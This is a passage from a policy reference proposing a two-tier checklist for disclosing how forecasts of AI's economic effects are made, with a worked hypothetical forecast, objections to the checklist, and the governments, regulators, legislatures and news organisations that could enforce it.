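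Researchers who use AI models to label texts have worked out in detail what to disclose. In *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues asked 80 experts to vote on possible items and kept those that more than two thirds supported. The resulting checklist, *GUIDE-LLM*, has 14 items, including the exact model version, the full prompts, any human checks of the output, and support from AI companies, such as free access to models. Researchers also have to say whether they changed their prompts after seeing interim results.

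Yin's idea of comparing results with other models got less than two thirds of the experts' votes, so it became an optional item. But the checklist covers uses from chatbots that talk to volunteers to software that sorts survey answers, and for many of them a second model would prove little. The case for comparing models is much stronger for exposure scores, which depend heavily on the model.

In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) recommend labelling with at least two families of models when the stakes justify it. In small tests on business texts, changes in wording, context or model shifted ratings by 12 to 85 percentage points. They also advise against AI labelling where experts disagree about the right answer. Exposure may well be such a case, since a careful rater could give the allergist's prescriptions 0, ½ or 1. A second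 rater would reveal some of that disagreement but wouldn't resolve it.

These practices are not yet common. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reviewed 93 papers on labelling with AI and found that only four raised concerns that labelling errors could distort statistical conclusions.

### A minimum list in two tiers

The list below is this reference's own synthesis of these proposals and the health and polling checklists, not an established standard. It has two tiers, like the checklist in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025), which separates what authors must report from what they should. In this list, the tier depends on how people use the figure. A short core applies to any figure a producer makes public.

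| Core item | What the producer states | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and unit | Exposure, time saved, potential value, growth or jobs; yearly or total; gross or net | Readers mistake exposed jobs for lost jobs |
| Baseline and dates | The path without AI, and the years covered | 32% above a path without AI is not 32% above today's GDP |
| Formula | Every step from the inputs to the headline figure | Nobody can redo the Senate staff's 97 million without the conversion rule |
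| Inputs | The value and source of each, marked as measured, borrowed or assumed | With one input missing, almost any result is possible |
| Range | Low and high results, and the input that moves them most | Readers learn which assumption to question first |
| Funder and interests | Who paid, who gains, and who could change or veto the text | Someone may have been able to stop an unwelcome result |

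The other six items apply when a government uses a figure to justify spending or a law, for example in a budget, a business case or the impact assessment of a bill.

| Further item | What the producer states | Why |
|---|---|---|
| AI capability | What AI can do in the forecast, and by when | Savings measured with the tools of 2023 may not hold in 2034 |
| Data and code | The files, or a way for an outsider to see them | Reruns found coding errors in about a quarter of 110 papers |
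| AI raters | Version, prompt, changes to the prompt, and a second model's results | A different model can triple average exposure |
| Surveys | Whom the researchers asked, how they found them, and the exact question | Nobody can tell what "95% of pilots fail" means without these |
| Test | The result, date and data series that would count against the figure | "Could add trillions" can never turn out wrong |
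| Corrections | Dated versions, with the reason for each change | A switch of rater can look like faster adoption |

Some figures have no formula. The equivalent for a survey of experts is the rule for combining the answers, and for a model of the whole economy it is a table of results for several values of each important input. A chief executive who guesses that half of all office jobs will disappear can complete most of the core with "my own judgement, no calculation". Readers would learn more from that than from most headlines about such guesses.

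Researchers disagree about how fully to report an AI rater's development. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that reporting only the final prompt is often not enough, and recommends detailed logs of prompts, settings and outputs. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) considers it unrealistic to report every prompt, and asks researchers to report only how they arrived at the final one, what they changed and how the changes affected the output. The second approach is probably enough for most forecasts, provided the forecaster keeps detailed logs in case someone asks for them. *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (2025) also asks for the dates on which researchers used the model and how they accessed it, which are easy to record at the time but hard to reconstruct later.

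A figure published with all the core disclosures is at level 2 on the checking scale. It reaches level 3 if it also comes with the disclosures on the longer list and the data and code are public. A government could bring a figure to level 4 by paying for an outside rerun before its largest decisions.

### The core for an invented forecast

Suppose the hypothetical consultancy finally prints its adoption rate and completes the core for its $40 billion forecast.

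| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim and unit | Forecast of extra GDP in the single year 2032, in 2026 dollars |
| Baseline and dates | GDP of $1 trillion in 2032 if firms adopt no more AI after 2026; finance ministry forecast |
| Formula | GDP × exposed share × adoption rate × cost saving: $1 trillion × 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.25 = $40 billion |
| Inputs | Exposed share 40%, from one AI model's task ratings; adoption 40%, assumed; saving 25%, average time saved in three experiments on office work |
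| Range | $12.5 billion to $55 billion, for an exposed share of 20–40% and adoption of 25–55%; adoption matters most |
| Funder and interests | A cloud computing company paid, and saw a draft but had no veto; the consultancy sells advice on AI |

This form would fit at the bottom of a press release, and a reader could learn a lot from it in ten minutes. The consultancy's central estimate uses the top of its own range for the exposed share, so new ratings could lower the forecast but hardly raise it. The adoption rate is a guess. The formula is also wrong, because the experiments measured workers' time but the consultancy applied the 25% to the whole cost of the work, including rent and equipment. If wages make up 55% of that cost, the forecast falls to $22 billion. The mistake isn't marked on the form, but a reader who knows where the 25% came from can find it.

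### The case against a minimum list

The core doesn't require open data, and there is a good reason not to require it. Payroll and AI companies can't publish their customers' records, which are often the best evidence available. If governments could use only open figures, they would have to ignore the payroll study of young workers and rely on the 2023 exposure scores, which are public but out of date. To meet the core, a company can publish an average without releasing the records behind it. For the longer list, it can show the records to an outsider in confidence, as Anthropic did with METR, as long as the public learns who the reviewer was, what they saw and what they had to leave out. Readers would still have to trust the reviewer, which no disclosure rule can fully make up for.

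Small producers have a different complaint, which is that they have less time for paperwork than a firm like McKinsey. If a charity with two researchers stops publishing because of the burden, it leaves the debate to organisations with commercial interests. The number of AI ratings needed shows how fast the burden could grow. For tasks that need a single label, Camuffo and colleagues recommend running three to five versions of the prompt 20 times each on two models. The 18,796 tasks in O\*NET would then need between 2.3 and 3.8 million ratings. Mouchel and colleagues collected about 263,000, using seven models and two runs.

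The charity could manage with far fewer. If a second model rated 500 randomly chosen tasks once each, the charity would know the gap between the two models' average scores to within roughly four percentage points, easily enough to detect a gap as large as the one Yin and her co-authors found. The core takes even less work, because anyone who has calculated a figure already has the formula and the inputs. If a ministry wants to base spending on the charity's work, it can pay for the rest.

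Critics of checklists can also point out that a dishonest forecaster could easily complete one. Someone who tries 20 prompts and gets estimates of the exposed share ranging from 15% to 45% can publish only the prompt that gave 45%. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* says that its reporting advice doesn't prevent such "prompt-hacking". Adding items is unlikely to help. *ELEVATE-GenAI* (2025), a set of reporting guidelines for language models in health economics, describes another checklist with 19 main items and 50 sub-items, and in health research authors have often skipped the most important items.

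Someone other than the forecaster should check the forecast, and a few of the disclosed items make this easy. Anyone can multiply the inputs and see whether they give the headline figure. A government analyst can run the published prompt on a model that the forecaster didn't choose. Neither check would catch a forecaster who picks a convenient adoption rate, but readers would at least see the rate labelled "assumed".

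Requiring full documentation could delay forecasts. A ministry that waits six months for a fully documented forecast may get one that describes last year's AI, and it can't put off decisions about training courses for that long. The core need not delay the forecast, since it records only what the forecaster already knows. The other items could follow within, say, 60 days, and officials could call the figure provisional until then.

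Poor documentation also causes delays. Mouchel and colleagues say that economists still use the 2023 scores partly because nobody designed the measurement to be rerun. Their own index runs on a schedule, with dated releases. It re-rates a task only when the most relevant news and research passages about it change, so each update requires fewer new ratings.

Yin and colleagues warn, however, that updating scores by rerunning an old rubric with a new model introduces a systematic bias relative to the original scores. Camuffo and colleagues suggest keeping a fixed set of test items and rerunning it whenever the model changes. Suppose an old and a new model rate the same 200 tasks using the same rubric, which describes the same AI system, and the new model's average is ten points higher. The difference comes from the change of rater, and the forecaster shouldn't report it as progress in AI.

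A disclosure rule could also penalize the companies that already publish the most. Anthropic publishes more detailed usage data than its competitors, so outsiders have been able to find more faults in it, while a company that publishes nothing avoids such criticism. Influence's *AI adoption surges into a transparency vacuum* (2026) reports that the largest AI companies are already among the least transparent, and increasingly withhold training code and dataset sizes to protect their competitive advantage. That finding concerns their models, not their economic research. But if every published figure brings twelve new duties, a cautious company may well publish fewer.

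Governments can reduce this risk by applying the rule only to figures they use themselves. A company could still publish whatever it liked, but it couldn't expect a minister to cite a figure without the core. This gives companies that want to influence policy a reason to disclose more. A company that prefers officials to know less would still have no reason to disclose, and nobody else has its usage records. Officials would then have to rely on surveys or ask the legislature to compel the company to hand over the data.

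The hardest objection to answer is that busy officials may take a completed form to mean that the forecast is correct. A well-documented bad forecast could then displace a good one that is poorly documented. Frey and Osborne's openness about their 47% estimate, for example, did not make their labels correct.

It would help if governments printed the core disclosures beside the figure instead of issuing a badge or score, because "adoption rate 40%, assumed" is more informative than a tick. They could also let officials cite an undocumented judgement by someone with a good record, provided they call it a judgement. Some officials would still confuse openness with accuracy. But officials already trust figures that come with almost no documentation, so the disclosure form would leave them worse off only if it made them much more credulous.

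### Who could require it

| Who | What they can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Government departments | Put disclosure into contracts; refuse to cite figures without the core | Ministers may want the figure |
| Statistics regulators | Criticise misuse in public | Little power over private forecasters |
| Legislatures | Question witnesses, ask for papers, pass laws | Often act after the decision |
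| News organisations | Keep undocumented figures out of headlines | Competitors may print them anyway |
| Producers | Publish the core without being asked | Can stop whenever they like |

Government departments could probably do the most to improve disclosure, because they decide which figures go into their own documents. When a department commissions a forecast, the contract can make the final payment depend on receiving the inputs, the code and the right to publish them. Without this term, the department may receive only a PDF.

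Contracts don't help with the many forecasts that officials get for free, so a department needs a citation rule for those. Officials could put a figure for AI's economic effect into a speech, strategy or business case only if they also gave the core items or said which were missing. Adding this rule to Britain's AQuA Book would take a paragraph. It would apply to forecasts from a New York bank as well as a London think tank, without restricting what either may publish.

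The analysts who apply the rule work for ministers who may like the figure, so an outside body would be better placed to reject it. Parker mentions that the British government is setting up an AI Economics Institute, modelled on its AI Security Institute. The institute could hold confidential copies of data and rerun the few forecasts that matter most, but only if it were free to publish results that embarrass the government.

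Legislatures are more independent, but they tend to examine forecasts late. In January 2025, the British government estimated that it could save £45 billion. Fudzilla's *UK's £45bn AI savings claim torn to shreds in parliament* (2025) reports that Nick Davies of the Institute for Government told MPs in October that this was a "huge amount", given that most government spending goes on salaries or infrastructure. WireByte's *UK Parliament Committee Criticizes Government's £45 Billion Digital Savings Claims* (2026) reports that the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called the estimate "minister-led hype" in June 2026. By then, the Spending Review that the estimate had informed was about a year old. If the government had published the core in January 2025, MPs could have asked about particular inputs before the money was committed.

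A legislature can also require the longer list by law for any figure the government submits with a bill or a budget. The law would have to cover the legislature's own figures too, since some, like the Senate staff's 97 million, come from inside Congress. A law that forced private forecasters to show their workings would be much harder to defend, and American courts might well strike it down because a forecast is a form of speech.

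Statistics regulators can act faster but have less power. One of the UK Statistics Authority's (2025) objectives is to publicly challenge the misuse of statistics. It does this largely through open letters, which can embarrass a politician of any party within weeks. The correspondence on its website includes a complaint from an MP, James Cartlidge, about a Wales Office post on defence spending, and a letter from the authority's chair to the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, about welfare spending.

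But the authority's regulatory arm, the Office for Statistics Regulation, regulates official statistics, and a bank's forecast isn't one, so it couldn't order Goldman Sachs to publish how it got from 15% to 7%. It might be able to criticise a minister who presented the bank's 300 million exposed jobs as jobs lost, since that would misuse a number in public debate.

News organisations could enforce the core more easily than anyone else. An editor could ask the reporter to fill it in before a figure goes into a headline. This would often take one phone call, and if a consultancy won't say what adoption rate it assumed, that is worth printing too. Fortune would have had to change its headline about MIT's Iceberg Index if an editor had filled in just the first item, because the developers say the index doesn't count jobs. But a newsroom that waits for an answer may lose readers to one that doesn't.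 News agencies may have the most influence, because many outlets reprint their stories.

Producers don't have to wait for any of this, and Karger and colleagues already publish most of what the longer list requires. A group of forecasters could copy AAPOR's scheme for pollsters, including its regular reviews. Members could still leave when a result became awkward, so the scheme would work better if departments also had a citation rule. Forecasters who left would then find it harder to get their figures into government documents.
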